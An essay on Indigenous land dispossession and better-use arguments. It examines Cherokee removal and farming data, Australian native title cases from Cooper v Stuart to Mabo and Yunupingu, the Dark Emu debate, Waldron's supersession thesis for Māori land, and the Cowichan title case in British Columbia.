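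Georgia kept Worcester in prison until 1833 and went on governing Cherokee land. It held a lottery for the land in 1832, while Cherokees still lived there. In October 1835 the Cherokee National Council unanimously rejected a treaty that offered $4.5 million for all the Nation's land in the East, as Gregg recounts. Two months later federal negotiators signed a treaty for up to $5 million with about twenty Cherokees at New Echota, Georgia. Neither John Ross, the principal chief, nor any other officer of the Nation took part, but the Senate ratified the treaty in 1836.

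A federal census in 1835 counted 16,542 Cherokees in the four states, excluding the people they enslaved. By early 1839 the government had moved nearly all of them to what is now Oklahoma, most under military force, though a community in western North Carolina stayed. Access Genealogy's *Treaty of 29 December 1835* gives the usual estimate that about 4,000 died of exposure, disease and starvation. That estimate came from Elizur Butler, a missionary doctor whom Georgia had imprisoned with Worcester. Later estimates range from about 2,000 to about 8,000, partly because scholars disagree about which deaths to attribute to removal. DocsTeach's *Register of Cherokee Indians Who Have Emigrated* reports that, in total, more than 70,000 Cherokee, Creek, Choctaw, Chickasaw and Seminole people were removed and more than 10,000 died.

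### What the Cherokees grew

The best evidence on Cherokee farming comes from the 1835 census. In Time and Place's *Cherokee Census of 1835* explains that the government took the census partly because the Removal Act required it to pay for improvements that added value to Indian land. Benjamin Currey, the official in charge, wanted a count of houses, farms and cultivated acres so that commissioners could put a price on the Cherokee country.

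Gregg studied the 2,344 households that had land and houses and grew corn, about 88 percent of all the households in the census. Of these, 2,154 held no slaves and cultivated an average of 12.65 acres. The other 190 cultivated about 79 acres each and held an average of seven or eight slaves. Gregg's averages imply a total of about 42,000 cultivated acres and 567,000 bushels of corn. The slaveholders made up 8 percent of these households but produced about 38 percent of the corn, much of it with the labour of enslaved people.

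*Evidence of Surplus Production in the Cherokee Nation Prior to Removal* (Wishart 1995) concludes that most Cherokee households produced surplus food. Gregg counts 793 households that sold grain, some of it to passing cattle drovers.

In his earlier study Gregg compared the Cherokee farms with those of white farmers who were working the same land in 1850.

| Average per farm | Cherokee, no slaves (1835) | White, no slaves (1850) | Cherokee, with slaves (1835) | White, with slaves (1850) |
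|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acres cultivated | 12.7 | 41.5 | 79.0 | 107.6 |
| Bushels of corn | 164 | 398 | 1,129 | 911 |
| Bushels of wheat | 0.2 | 15.8 | 10.0 | 53.5 |
| Bushels of corn per acre | 14.9 | 12.6 | 16.4 | 10.6 |

The Cherokees grew more corn per acre, but Gregg warns that this measure is misleading. Small farms often have higher yields, and white farmers used more of their land for other crops. He estimates that, with equal land and labour, white farms without slaves would still have grown about 71 percent more corn and wheat than Cherokee farms without slaves. Among slaveholders, the Cherokee farms would have grown about 17.5 percent more. The two sets of figures are fifteen years apart, which makes the comparison less certain, though Gregg thinks farming methods changed little in that time.

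The settlers produced far more in total because there were more of them. After removal, the two largest Alabama counties formed from Cherokee land grew about 632,000 bushels of corn, according to figures in Rozema (2012). Gregg's averages imply that all the Cherokee farms in Alabama had grown only about 90,000. The areas do not match exactly, but the difference is large, and someone who cared only about total output could cite it in favour of settlement. But it does not support expelling the Cherokee farmers, who could have kept growing their 90,000 bushels while settlers ploughed other land.

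Not every Cherokee farmer was trying to produce as much as possible. In 1850 the Cherokees who had stayed in North Carolina had much smaller surpluses than their white neighbours. They worked in teams called *gadugi*, which shared out food according to need. Gregg interprets this as a way to ensure every household had enough to live on, which mattered more to poor families than extra grain to sell.

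### The reasons officials gave

Some officials denied that most Cherokees had changed. In 1830 Lewis Cass, who soon became Jackson's Secretary of War, wrote that only a small group of mixed white and Cherokee ancestry had taken up the government's programme. A House committee put the number of families with any level of civilisation at 230. In the 1835 census, more than three times as many households sold grain. Gregg found that among households without slaves, ancestry made no difference to the chance of selling grain once he allowed for factors such as farm size and location. The 1835 census came five years after the committee's report, but in June 1828 the Cherokee Phoenix had already printed tables from a census that the Nation's legislature ordered in 1824, to show how far its districts had advanced.

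Wishart notes that supporters of removal also argued that the Cherokees could progress only if they lived apart from white people. Jackson said that removal would free Indians from the power of the states and let them "pursue happiness in their own way". Settlers and state officials were a real danger to the Cherokees, but the federal government had promised by treaty to keep intruders out, and it could have kept that promise instead of moving the Cherokees. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the denial that the Cherokees had made progress, since much of their progress had come while they lived beside white farmers.

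Another reason for removal was jurisdiction. Jackson had told Congress in 1829 that he would not allow the Cherokees to set up an independent government inside Georgia and Alabama, and that they must emigrate or obey state law. Better farming could not answer this objection. The 1827 constitution, which showed how closely the Cherokees had followed the American example, made the conflict with Georgia worse. The state also wanted the gold, which a duty to cultivate the soil did not entitle it to mine.

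A defender of Vattel could reply that the Cherokees' farming met only half of his condition, because he also said that a nation may not keep more land than it can settle and cultivate. The treaty of 1835 ceded about 7.9 million acres, of which the Cherokees had ploughed about half of 1 percent. Much of the rest was mountain, and families used woodland for timber and game, but on a strict reading of §209 settlers could still have claimed a good deal of the unploughed land.

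Under Vattel's rule, Georgians would still have had to show that they were short of land. In 1830 the state had about 517,000 people, roughly nine per square mile, which was very sparse by European standards. Even if they had shown a shortage, the rule would have let them confine the Cherokees to a smaller territory, where the Cherokees would have kept their farms, towns and government, but not remove the whole nation.

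The Cherokee also lost their ploughed fields to the lottery and the treaty. Gregg describes how, before the treaty, lottery winners and other intruders forced Joseph Vann, the largest slaveholder in the Nation, to leave his home at Spring Place, Georgia. By both Vattel's standard and Locke's, no one else could claim Vann's cultivated land.

By promising to pay for improvements, the government accepted that they belonged to someone, so only the override form of the better-use argument could justify taking them. But on fields that Cherokees already farmed, the relevant gain was only what settlers could produce beyond the existing harvest. Settlers could have achieved most of the increase in output by farming the uncultivated land around those fields.

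## Australia, from "practically unoccupied" land to native title

Britain began to colonise Australia in 1788 and made no treaties there like those the United States made with the Cherokee. For two centuries, courts held that the Crown became the owner of all the land when it took over the government. The High Court of Australia abandoned that rule in *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)* (1992) and recognised native title, meaning land rights that come from Indigenous law and custom. Australians often call the old rule *terra nullius*, a term from international law for land that belongs to no one and that a state can therefore acquire by occupying it.

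### A colony without a treaty

English law distinguished countries the king had conquered or gained by treaty from countries his subjects had settled. According to William Blackstone, the leading legal writer of the eighteenth century, a conquered people kept its laws until the king changed them, while settlers in "desert uninhabited" country brought English law with them. Officials classed New South Wales as settled, although people lived there. Joseph Banks, the naturalist on Captain Cook's voyage of 1770, had reported very few people on the coast and guessed that the interior was empty. In *Mabo*, Justices Deane and Gaudron cite modern estimates of 300,000 to a million or more people on the continent in 1788.

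The colonists soon had evidence that the land was in use. In 1804 Governor King questioned three Aboriginal people about threats to burn settlers' wheat on the Hawkesbury River. They said that settlers had taken the river banks, the only places where their people could find food, and that they would be satisfied with a few places downstream. King thought the request "so just and so equitable" that he promised to allow no more farms there, but the colony later broke his promise.

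In 1835 a colonist, John Batman, made a treaty with Aboriginal elders to buy a large tract where Melbourne now stands. The governor refused to recognise it. Lord Glenelg, the minister for the colonies, wrote that letting Aboriginal people sell land to private buyers would "subvert the foundation" of all property rights in New South Wales. Glenelg was worried about the settlers' titles, and his objection did not depend on whether the sellers farmed the land.

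In 1847 the colony's Supreme Court held that the Crown had owned the "waste lands" since 1788 because they had "no other proprietor". Locke used "waste" to mean land that nobody tilled, but in colonial land law it came to mean any land the Crown had not yet granted, even if someone tilled it.

### A dispute over ten acres

The best-known statement of the old view comes from a case to which no Aboriginal person was a party. In 1823 the governor granted William Hutchinson 1,400 acres in Sydney but kept the right to take back up to ten acres for public purposes. The government took ten acres for a park in 1882, and William Cooper, who by then held the estate, sued. He relied on the rule against perpetuities, which bars property conditions that might take effect generations later.

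Cooper lost in the Privy Council (*Cooper v Stuart*, 1889). Lord Watson reasoned that English law had applied from the start because the colony had been "practically unoccupied, without settled inhabitants or settled law". In his view, though, only the parts that suited a young colony applied, and the rule Cooper relied on did not suit one because a governor could not foresee which plots a future town would need.

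Watson gave no evidence for his description of the colony, or for his statement that it had "no land law or tenure" when Britain annexed it. He was deciding which law governed a Crown grant and did not need to decide who had owned the land in 1788. *No Decorous Veil* calls the remark dictum, a comment that does not bind later courts, but notes that Australian lawyers accepted it as binding.

### A system of law without property

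In *Milirrpum v Nabalco* (1971), members of the Rirratjingu and Gumatj, Aboriginal clans from the Gove Peninsula in the Northern Territory, asked a court to recognise their ownership of land. They challenged leases that allowed Nabalco to mine bauxite on it. Basten (2008), in *Human Rights and the Rule of Law*, calls the case the first real native title claim litigated in Australia.

Justice Blackburn heard detailed evidence about the clans' customs and found "a subtle and elaborate system" that gave them a stable social order. He wrote that if any system could be called "a government of laws, and not of men", it was theirs. Watson's description was therefore false of these clans. But Blackburn ruled that whether New South Wales had been a settled colony was a question of law that the Privy Council had already decided, so new evidence could not change the answer. He also held that native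 title did not exist in a settled colony unless a statute created it, and that the clans had not proved that their ancestors had the same links to the same land in 1788.

Blackburn thought the clans would have lost even without these obstacles, because what they had was not property. He took property to include the rights to use a thing, to exclude others from it and to sell or give it away, and found that the clans' relationship to the land did not meet this test. The last requirement is hard to defend, since English families long used legal settlements to stop their heirs from selling estates they plainly owned. In *Mabo*, Justice Brennan replied that if a community can keep everyone else off its land, it has a proprietary interest whether or not it can sell.

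Locke and Vattel had asked whether people tilled the soil, while Blackburn asked whether their law resembled English land law. Failing either test can be used to argue that a people has no title to its land, as the no-title form of the better-use argument requires, and people can fail Blackburn's test however well they farm. LSJ's *Native title older and deeper than the Constitution* notes that Blackburn's decision led to an inquiry and then to a 1976 statute that began returning land in the Northern Territory to its traditional owners.

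### The Western Sahara opinion

In December 1974 the United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether Western Sahara had been *terra nullius* when Spain colonised it in 1884. In their 1975 opinion, the judges unanimously answered that it had not. They found that states at the time did not treat land as ownerless if its inhabitants had "a social and political organization". States usually acquired such territory through agreements with local rulers. Many of the inhabitants of Western Sahara were nomadic herders, so the court did not require farming.

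The opinion addressed sovereignty and left open who owned particular pastures. It also relied on what states did in the 1880s, which is weaker evidence about 1788. One judge, Fouad Ammoun, went further and endorsed an argument by Zaire that would rule out treating any inhabited land as *terra nullius*. He thought Vattel agreed, but Brennan in *Mabo* cites Vattel for the claim that Europeans could occupy land its inhabitants left uncultivated. Both judges could find support in Vattel, who discussed empty countries in one section and wandering peoples in the next.

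### What *Mabo* changed

The Murray Islands, in the Torres Strait between Queensland and New Guinea, cover about nine square kilometres. Queensland annexed them in 1879. In May 1982, according to the Australian Dictionary of Biography, five Meriam people from the islands sued to assert their right to the land. Queensland replied that annexation had made the Crown the owner of the land.

The Meriam owned at least their gardens by Locke's test. They grew yams, and skill at gardening brought prestige. A British captain reported in 1882 that families handed down small plots from father to son and "absolutely refuse to sell their land at any price". The judges could have ruled for the Meriam on the ground that they were gardeners, without changing the rule for the mainland. Brennan, who wrote the leading judgment, refused to ask whether the Meriam stood higher "in the scale of social organization"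 than Aboriginal people elsewhere. He thought that distinction would discriminate by race.

Brennan's argument depends on the difference between governing a country and owning its land. He held that when Britain annexed territory, the Crown gained a "radical title", which let it grant land to others or take land for its own use. This amounts to full ownership only where nobody else owns the land. Earlier judges had assumed that nobody did because they thought Indigenous people too primitive to have property. Brennan rejected the assumption as false and discriminatory, and concluded that native title had survived annexation. Six of the seven judges agreed that the common law recognised it.

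| Question | The older rule | *Mabo* |
|---|---|---|
| Did the Crown gain sovereignty? | Yes | Yes, and no Australian court may review it |
| Who owned inhabited land after annexation? | The Crown | The people who held it under their own laws and customs |
| Must they have farmed it? | Farming gave them no title | No |
| Could the Crown then grant it to others? | Yes | Yes, and a grant that conflicts with native title ends it |
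| Did the Crown owe damages for doing so? | No | No, by four judges to three, subject to a 1975 law against racial discrimination |

Justices Deane and Gaudron wrote that native title could cover uncultivated hunting grounds. Justice Toohey added that people in a harsh climate often follow food and water, and that a nomadic life is consistent with occupying land. He wanted courts to judge whether land use was meaningful from the point of view of the society using the land.

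The Crown's power to end native title limited what most Aboriginal people could gain. On the main island, the Meriam had lost two acres when Queensland leased the land to missionaries. Brennan explained that setting land aside for a future courthouse does not end native title, but building the courthouse does. Railways, most leases and sales of freehold land also end it, but a national park does not necessarily do so. Native title therefore survived mainly where governments had found no conflicting use for the land.

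Native title also depended on continuity. Brennan held that a group loses its title if it stops observing its traditional laws and customs, even if colonists caused this by driving it off its land. The groups that colonists had dispossessed most completely were therefore often the least able to claim title. Deane and Gaudron were inclined to think that a group still living on its land would keep its title even if it gave up its old customs.

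Brennan left past grants alone because he thought judges could correct an unjust rule only if doing so did not "fracture the skeleton" of the legal system, and millions of Australians held land that traced back to a Crown grant. That is a reason not to upset their titles now, but it does not show that the original grants were just.

Brennan's treatment of sovereignty is less satisfying. If the inhabitants had laws and owned their land, it is unclear how Britain could have acquired the right to govern them by settlement. He answered only that an Australian court cannot review the Crown's acquisition of territory. The Advocate, a Canadian legal magazine, also criticises him for conflating *terra nullius*, which concerns how a state acquires territory, with the status of a settled colony, which determines what law applies there. The criticism seems fair, but it does not undermine his conclusion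 about land, because neither doctrine determines who owns a particular field.

Justice Dawson, who dissented, thought Queensland had exercised full ownership from the beginning and had merely allowed the Meriam to stay. He wrote that any land rights they were to have should come from parliament. In 1993, parliament passed the Native Title Act, which let Indigenous people across the country claim land that governments had not granted away.

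### Paying for what the Commonwealth took

The Gumatj clan, which had lost in 1971, later went back to court to seek compensation for land on the same peninsula. The Commonwealth, Australia's national government, had taken the land for itself or granted it to others between 1939 and 1969. Australia's constitution allows the Commonwealth to acquire property only on "just terms". The Commonwealth argued that this requirement did not limit its power to make laws for territories, and that ending native title was not an acquisition of property because the Crown had always been able to end it.

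The High Court of Australia rejected both arguments in *Commonwealth of Australia v Yunupingu* (2025). According to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal briefing no. 131* (2025), the court held that the guarantee covers laws for the territories, and that the Commonwealth acquires property when it ends native title by making a conflicting grant or by taking the land for itself. The four judges in *Mabo* who denied damages were describing the common law, so a constitutional right to compensation does not conflict with their decision.

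*Mabo* had left governments able to end native title, much as the override form of the better-use argument would allow, but without having to show any gain and often without having to pay. *Yunupingu* requires the Commonwealth to pay, but the state constitutions impose no similar duty. Allens' *High Court rules on Commonwealth liability for native title acquisitions in the NT* (2025) notes that state governments were responsible for ending most of the native title lost before 1975. The court left the amount owed to the Gumatj for later proceedings.

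### Fire, grain and the *Dark Emu* debate

Historians and archaeologists have argued about how Aboriginal people used the land. In *The Biggest Estate on Earth* (2011), the historian Bill Gammage argues that Aboriginal people managed the whole continent with fire. He draws on paintings and descriptions by colonists, many of whom compared the country to an English gentleman's park. In his account, people burned patches at different times so that fresh grass would draw kangaroos to where hunters could find them, and left other patches unburned for shelter. Where the burning stopped, scrub often grew over the grass. Some ecologists doubt that people managed every region so closely, because soil, drought and lightning can also keep country open.

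The writer Bruce Pascoe goes further in *Dark Emu* (2014), arguing that many Aboriginal people were farmers who sowed and stored grain, built dams and lived in villages. Much of his evidence comes from explorers' journals. Thomas Mitchell, for example, described heaps of harvested grass stretching for miles near the Darling River. Pascoe also discusses large stone fish traps at Brewarrina in New South Wales and channels that the Gunditjmara people of Victoria built to catch eels.

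The anthropologist Peter Sutton and the archaeologist Keryn Walshe reply to Pascoe in *Farmers or Hunter-Gatherers?* (2021). They accept that Aboriginal people harvested and stored seed, built fish traps and changed the land with fire, but deny that this amounts to farming. Sutton calls the people who lived this way "hunter-gatherers-plus". He and Walshe find little evidence that people regularly sowed crops and much evidence that they moved camp with the seasons. In their view, Aboriginal people understood how plants grow but had no need to farm, and many groups relied on ceremonies to keep food species plentiful. They also accuse Pascoe of quoting explorers selectively.

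Sutton and Walshe have the better case on whether farming was widespread. A heap of cut grass shows that people harvested it, but not that they planted it. Gammage's evidence is harder for a follower of Locke to dismiss, because regular burning is work that improves land, even if nobody ploughs or fences it. Locke would have to explain why the labour of ploughing creates ownership if burning does not.

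Sutton and Walshe also object that Pascoe, like the colonists, treats farming as an advance on hunting and gathering in *Dark Emu*, and so tries to win respect for Aboriginal people by portraying them as similar to Europeans. Pascoe can reply that he is correcting a false history, and that colonists who thought farmers owned their land should have respected any farms they found. He can argue this without agreeing that ownership depends on farming.

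But the argument protects only the people who farmed. If Mitchell's grass was a crop, Locke's rule would give the people of the Darling their grain fields and leave desert hunters with nothing. It would also make every group's title depend on new archaeological discoveries. Under *Mabo*, a group has to prove its connection to the land through its own laws and customs, so its claim would survive even if Sutton and Walshe were right that none of the fields in *Dark Emu* were farmed. Sutton, who has worked on dozens of Aboriginal land claims, can deny that the claimants' ancestors were farmers without weakening their case.

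## Māori land and the claim that injustice can be superseded

Britain began with a treaty in New Zealand, unlike in Australia. In the Treaty of Waitangi (1840), Māori chiefs gave the Crown authority to govern and the sole right to buy any land they chose to sell. The English text promised them "full exclusive and undisturbed possession" of their lands, forests and fisheries for as long as they wanted to keep them. The Māori text gave the Crown *kāwanatanga*, or government, and left the chiefs *tino rangatiratanga*, or full chieftainship, so people still disagree about how much jurisdiction the chiefs gave up. But both texts left the land with its owners, and neither required them to farm it.

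### Earl Grey's waste-land policy

In December 1846 Earl Grey, the British minister for the colonies, instructed the governor to treat uncultivated Māori land as Crown waste. He rejected the view that a people owns all the land it customarily uses. Following Thomas Arnold, a former headmaster of Rugby School, he argued that property in land comes from labour. He accepted that Māori grew crops, but thought they occupied only a tiny part of the country. Under the royal instructions sent with his letter, officials would recognise a Māori claim only where people had lived on the land or worked it. This was the no-title form of the better-use argument, and it contradicted a promise about forests that the Crown had made six years earlier.

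William Martin, the colony's chief justice, wrote a pamphlet against the policy, and George Selwyn, the Anglican bishop, protested that it broke the treaty. Te Wherowhero, a powerful Waikato chief, joined other Māori leaders in writing to Queen Victoria about rumours that the government meant to take their land. The governor, George Grey (no relation to the earl), told London in 1847 that Māori also lived on fern root, fish, eels, ducks and wild pigs. He argued that they would lose some of their most important food if the Crown left them only their gardens. His point also counts against the surplus form, because it shows that Māori needed land they did not plough.

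The same year, in *R v Symonds*, the colony's Supreme Court held that settlers could not buy land directly from Māori. But Justice Chapman wrote that, at least in peacetime, the Crown could end Māori title only with "the free consent of the Native occupiers". Māori greatly outnumbered the colonists and had just fought a war against British troops in the north, so seizing the forests would also have been dangerous. Earl Grey backed down and said the government would honour the treaty.

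The legal philosopher Waldron (2004) reports in *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis* that the Crown bought 34 million acres of the South Island from the Ngāi Tahu tribe for just over £14,750, or about a tenth of a penny an acre. The tribe kept 35,000 acres, roughly one for every thousand it lost. The Waitangi Tribunal, which the New Zealand government set up in 1975 to hear Māori grievances, found that the Crown had acted unconscionably and had repeatedly broken the treaty.

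Because only the Crown could buy, Ngāi Tahu could not look for a better offer. From 1850 the Canterbury Association sold land in the same region to settlers at £3 an acre, although much of that price paid for surveys, churches and the settlers' passages. The test of cultivation also came back in a dispute over what the tribe had kept in the largest purchase, which Henry Kemp negotiated in 1848. The Māori deed left the tribe its homes and its *mahinga kai*, or food-gathering places. The English translation called the *mahinga kai* "plantations", and in 1868 the Native Land Court ruled that they did not include hunting grounds.

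### Three waterholes

Jeremy Waldron, whose settler ancestors planted orchards in the South Island, accepts that the Crown wronged Māori. His supersession thesis concerns whether it is still unjust today that others hold the land. He explains it with three stories about a dry plain where several groups each have their own waterhole.

In the first story, a group called the Gs has fairly acquired a waterhole. Every group has enough water, so the Gs may reasonably tell their neighbours, the Fs, to drink elsewhere. Then a drought dries up every other waterhole in the east. The Gs may no longer keep the Fs away, and they may have to ration the water so that everyone in the east has enough. What owners may do with their property therefore depends partly on what other people need.

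In the second story, the Fs force their way into the Gs' waterhole out of greed while there is still plenty of water, and refuse to share their own. This is unjust, and they ought to leave. Later the same drought comes and the Fs' own waterhole dries up. If the Fs had stayed at home, the Gs would now have to let them in, as in the first story. Waldron concludes that although the invasion was still wrong, the Fs' presence is no longer unjust, and they may stay and share the water.

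In the third story, the Fs are partly to blame for their own need. If they had stayed at home, they could have walked to another waterhole in the west when theirs failed. Because they moved in with the Gs, they are now too far away to reach it. Waldron grants, for the sake of argument, that thieves deserve no help with a problem they made for themselves. But the Fs' small children did nothing wrong, and many of them would die on the walk, so the Gs have to share with them, at least until they can safely move.

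Anyone who accepts the first story will find the second hard to reject. If thirsty strangers have a claim on the Gs' water, there would have to be a reason to deny the same claim to thirsty people whose grandparents stole some of it. The stories are less helpful about how much the Fs may claim, because the Fs need the water to survive and have no other source, which is true of few people who hold colonised land.

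### What has to change

Time alone does not supersede an injustice. Circumstances have to change, and in the waterhole stories they do so in a single season. Waldron notes that later events may also make an injustice worse. He lists three kinds of change that could matter. First, the people who now hold a resource may come to depend on it and have no practicable way to live elsewhere. Second, they may grow attached to it while the people who lost it build their lives around other things. Third, the balance of power between the groups may settle into a new pattern.

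Higher productivity is not enough either. Suppose the Fs raise cattle and get twice as much food from each barrel of water as the Gs do. If the Fs' own waterhole is still full, they have no better claim to the Gs' water than before. Supersession therefore differs from a better-use argument, in which the extra food would count in the Fs' favour. It is closer to Grotius's rule that a starving man may take food.

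Waldron says that New Zealand's population has grown about twentyfold since 1840, that European methods have made mountain country farmable, and that most people, Māori and *pākehā* (New Zealanders of European descent), now live in cities. He thinks it incredible that justice could require the same distribution of land now as it did then. The growth in population supports his argument, since millions of *pākehā* have no other country that would take them. But the growth in productivity partly weakens it, because if an acre feeds more people than it used to, the country can feed everyone from fewer acres, which makes it easier to give some land back.

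The need to stay in a country also does not settle who should own particular parts of it. The Tribunal's findings cast doubt on the leases of the great sheep farms where Waldron's great-grandfather worked. A sheep farmer could pay rent to Ngāi Tahu instead of the Crown without having to leave New Zealand. Waldron objects to letting the original owners set the terms on which everyone else uses the land. He thinks people who come to live side by side should share what is there "as though they were a new community". This view goes well beyond the waterhole stories, which show only that the Gs must let others drink.

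Waldron's argument from attachment is also weaker for Ngāi Tahu than for many other groups. The tribe began protesting about Kemp's purchase in 1849 and kept up its claim for nearly 150 years. Waldron replies that people can organise their lives around getting something back without depending on it as they once did. He may be right about a farm or a fishery, but it is less clear why the same should hold for a mountain that matters to a people because of their ancestors.

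Patton (2005), in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, accepts that unjustly acquired property can become just in limited circumstances, but doubts that the colonisation of Australia meets the conditions. One reason for doubt is that much of the land Aboriginal people have claimed since *Mabo* is land that governments never granted to anyone else. If nobody else lives on a stretch of desert, returning it to its traditional owners deprives no one of a home or a living. Someone could therefore accept that supersession applies to the suburbs of Sydney but deny that it applies to most of the continent.

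### Returning land and paying for the wrong

Even if the Gs must go on sharing their waterhole, the Fs may still owe them something for the years of theft. Restitution means returning the thing itself, while compensation makes up for a loss in some other way. Supersession directly affects only restitution. In his 2004 article, Waldron treats compensation for the original wrong as a separate question, though he says descendants may be due "at least symbolic compensation".

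Harrison (2021), in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, argues that Waldron's earlier work blurs this distinction. Harrison uses "reparation" to mean redress that a wrongdoer owes the person he injured, which may include an apology as well as money. If a third group gave the Gs enough water to cover their losses, the Fs would still owe them reparation, because the Fs did the harm. Harrison accepts that a group may have to keep what it took if its members would otherwise die. But the group can usually apologise, pay for past use or help restore the other group's self-government without risking anyone's life.

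On Harrison's account, a claim to reparation depends on an injury, which makes the account hard to apply when the victims are long dead. Colonisation affected who met and had children with whom, so most Ngāi Tahu people alive today would never have been born without it. They therefore cannot easily say that it left them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Philosophers call this the nonidentity problem. It is also hard to show that a particular person's poverty today results from a purchase made in 1848.

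Lambrecht (2025), in *Supersession-Proof Reparations*, tries to avoid both problems by basing the claim on the wrong itself. An action can wrong someone without making them worse off, as when a stranger naps in your bed while you are away and you never find out. If a wrong is enough to create a claim, nobody has to compare the descendants with people who might have lived instead. But Lambrecht still has to explain why the living can claim redress for a wrong done to the dead.

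That is easier if the claimant is a tribe that existed both then and now, though Lambrecht discusses only the claims of individuals. Waldron doubts that tribes solve the problem, because they have changed so much and many descendants of former members now have little to do with them. His doubt applies poorly to Ngāi Tahu, which organised and pursued its claim in every generation.

In a later reply to critics, Waldron says that supersession cannot cancel the compensation owed for the original wrong. He adds that an unpaid debt can grow, and that each further period of wrongful possession creates a new debt. If the Fs stole water for thirty years before the drought, they owe the Gs for all thirty years and for the delay in paying. The drought only prevents new debts of that kind. This is a large concession, because a century of rent on most of the South Island could be worth more than much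 of the land. In its 1998 settlement with Ngāi Tahu, the Crown apologised, returned some sites and paid NZ$170 million, a small fraction of what the tribe had lost.

### Sharing water without giving up the waterhole

Suppose the Gs' waterhole yields 100 barrels a day and each group needs 40 to survive. Before the drought, the Fs were entitled to none of it but took 50. After the drought, they need 40 barrels from it, which leaves 20 that nobody needs to survive. If the two groups start a new community, an equal division gives each of them 50, the same amount the Fs were taking by force. If the Gs' history with the waterhole still gives them a greater claim to it, they might keep all 20 spare barrels and have 60.

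Lukas Meyer and Timothy Waligore defend the second kind of answer, which they call partial supersession. They also describe dormant supersession, which lasts only as long as the need does, so the Fs would have to go home if rain refilled their old waterhole. Meyer and Waligore think the Fs could gain a permanent right to stay if generations of them became so attached to the place that expelling them would be wrong.

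Julio Montero argues that need may give the Fs a right to use the water without making them its owners. The Gs would keep their title, and the Fs might owe them compensation, or have to move if they found water elsewhere. He applies this to Argentina, which he thinks should respect the rights Indigenous peoples held before colonisation, provided that everyone in the territory has at least the minimum that justice requires.

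Waldron now accepts that supersession comes in degrees and that his waterholes are an extreme case. But he denies that the Fs' share must always be smaller because of how they arrived or because the Gs were there first. He argues persuasively that the Fs' children should not go thirsty as a punishment for their parents' theft. In this example, though, nobody goes thirsty if the Gs have 60 barrels, and giving the Gs the extra water need not be a punishment. The Gs can claim it because it was theirs and nobody else has needed it enough to override their claim.

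### Whether the thesis rewards theft

The most common objection to the supersession thesis is that it encourages people to seize land and hold it until their grandchildren have nowhere else to go. Waldron considers this objection in the case of Israeli settlements in the territories Israel occupied in 1967. He regards the settlements as unjust, and replies that the thesis neither permits anyone to commit an injustice nor gives anyone a reason to tolerate one. As long as the settlements are unjust, governments should stop and remove them. If anything, the risk that a theft will become irreversible is a reason to act sooner, and that risk may add to the victims' suffering now.

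He also thinks the conditions for supersession are not met there. The settlers live within a day's walk of a state that would take them back, whereas *pākehā* New Zealanders have no such state. But he accepts, as a disturbing consequence of his view, that if one group drives another out and the exiles have no real prospect of returning, the new population may eventually have a just claim to stay. He leaves open whether Palestinians who fled or were expelled in 1948 still have a right to return.

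Some critics would publicly deny that injustice can be superseded, to deter future thefts. Waldron compares this to hanging an innocent man to frighten criminals. If justice now requires the Gs to share with the Fs' children, refusing the children water to discourage other invaders would itself be unjust. Waldron seems right about the children, but his argument doesn't settle which rules a government should adopt in advance. Meyer and Waligore point out that people can compare public principles of justice by the behaviour those principles encourage. A state could let the wrongdoers' descendants stay and still make the wrongdoers pay so much that nobody gains by waiting for an injustice to be superseded.

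### Whose standards decide

Someone has to judge which changes in circumstances matter. Gordon Christie, an Inuvialuit legal scholar, argues that applying supersession in British Columbia pushes aside Indigenous law and morality, because others have already decided what counts as a relevant need or a lasting connection to land. A people that believes its bond with a river can never lapse will not accept that the bond weakened because its children moved to a city. Waldron concedes that his account of such bonds is thin and that Indigenous understandings should supplement it.

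Burke Hendrix instead objects on grounds of consistency. In countries like Canada and New Zealand, the law generally lets a family keep an inherited estate even when its neighbours are much poorer. Hendrix thinks that if inherited title works this way for everyone else, Indigenous peoples may fairly appeal to it too. Waldron grants that they often have little choice but to do so. Waldron's own principle would also require redistributing much wealth among settlers' descendants, so a government that applied it only to Indigenous land would be inconsistent.

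Waldron also applies supersession to jurisdiction. He argues that people now expect a state to do many things that no government did in 1840, and that sovereignty should not go back to groups that cannot do them. This is much closer to a better-use argument than his waterhole argument is, because it depends on how well each government would perform. Waldron denies that a similar gap in performance could have justified taking power in the first place, so he needs to explain why it counts against returning power now. He could appeal to the people who already depend on hospitals and pensions, but an Indigenous government could keep those services running by taking over gradually or sharing power.

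Esme Murdock objects that Waldron takes the present functions of the colonial state as the proper standard, although many institutions in the United States grew out of ones that oppressed Indigenous and Black people. She regards colonisation as ongoing, with no finished injustice for later events to supersede. Waldron answers that if she is right, the conditions for supersession have not yet arisen. This reply preserves his thesis but makes it much less useful to anyone defending the present distribution of land.

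### *Cowichan Tribes v. Canada*

A current Canadian case raises these questions about land that now has houses and warehouses on it. In August 2025 Justice Barbara Young of the Supreme Court of British Columbia, a trial court, ruled on a Cowichan claim to 1,846 acres beside the Fraser River in Richmond, near Vancouver. The Cowichan once had a summer fishing village there. *Case Comment* (Hickling, 2026) reports that the case took 513 days of evidence and argument, involved 86 lawyers and ended in a judgment of 863 pages.

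Young found that the Cowichan hold Aboriginal title, Canada's equivalent of native title, to about 740 acres. According to OKT Law (2025), no Canadian court had previously declared such title over land that others hold in fee simple, the ordinary form of full ownership. Global News reported that Young ruled that the Crown's and the city's titles were defective and invalid. She also ruled that the government had unjustifiably infringed Cowichan title by granting land there to private owners.

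Canadian law lets governments infringe Aboriginal title if they can justify it, and the purposes can include farming, mining and settlement. This is a version of the override form, and in Young's view the government had not met its conditions. She left the private titles in place, but called Aboriginal title a "senior and prior interest" and said that the owners' rights "may not be exercised in their fullest form". She suspended her decision for 18 months, until about February 2027, so that the Cowichan, the Crown and the city could make arrangements.

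The private owners had taken no part in the trial. In 2017 the court had refused to make the Cowichan notify them formally, apparently because the Cowichan were not trying to invalidate their titles. Montrose Properties, which owns about 300 of the 740 acres, sought to be heard after the trial (Daily Hive, *Richmond developer appeals judge's refusal to reopen Cowichan Aboriginal title case*). In June 2026 Young refused to reopen the trial, calling the request an "abuse of process" (The Canadian Press, 2026). Montrose appealed in July.

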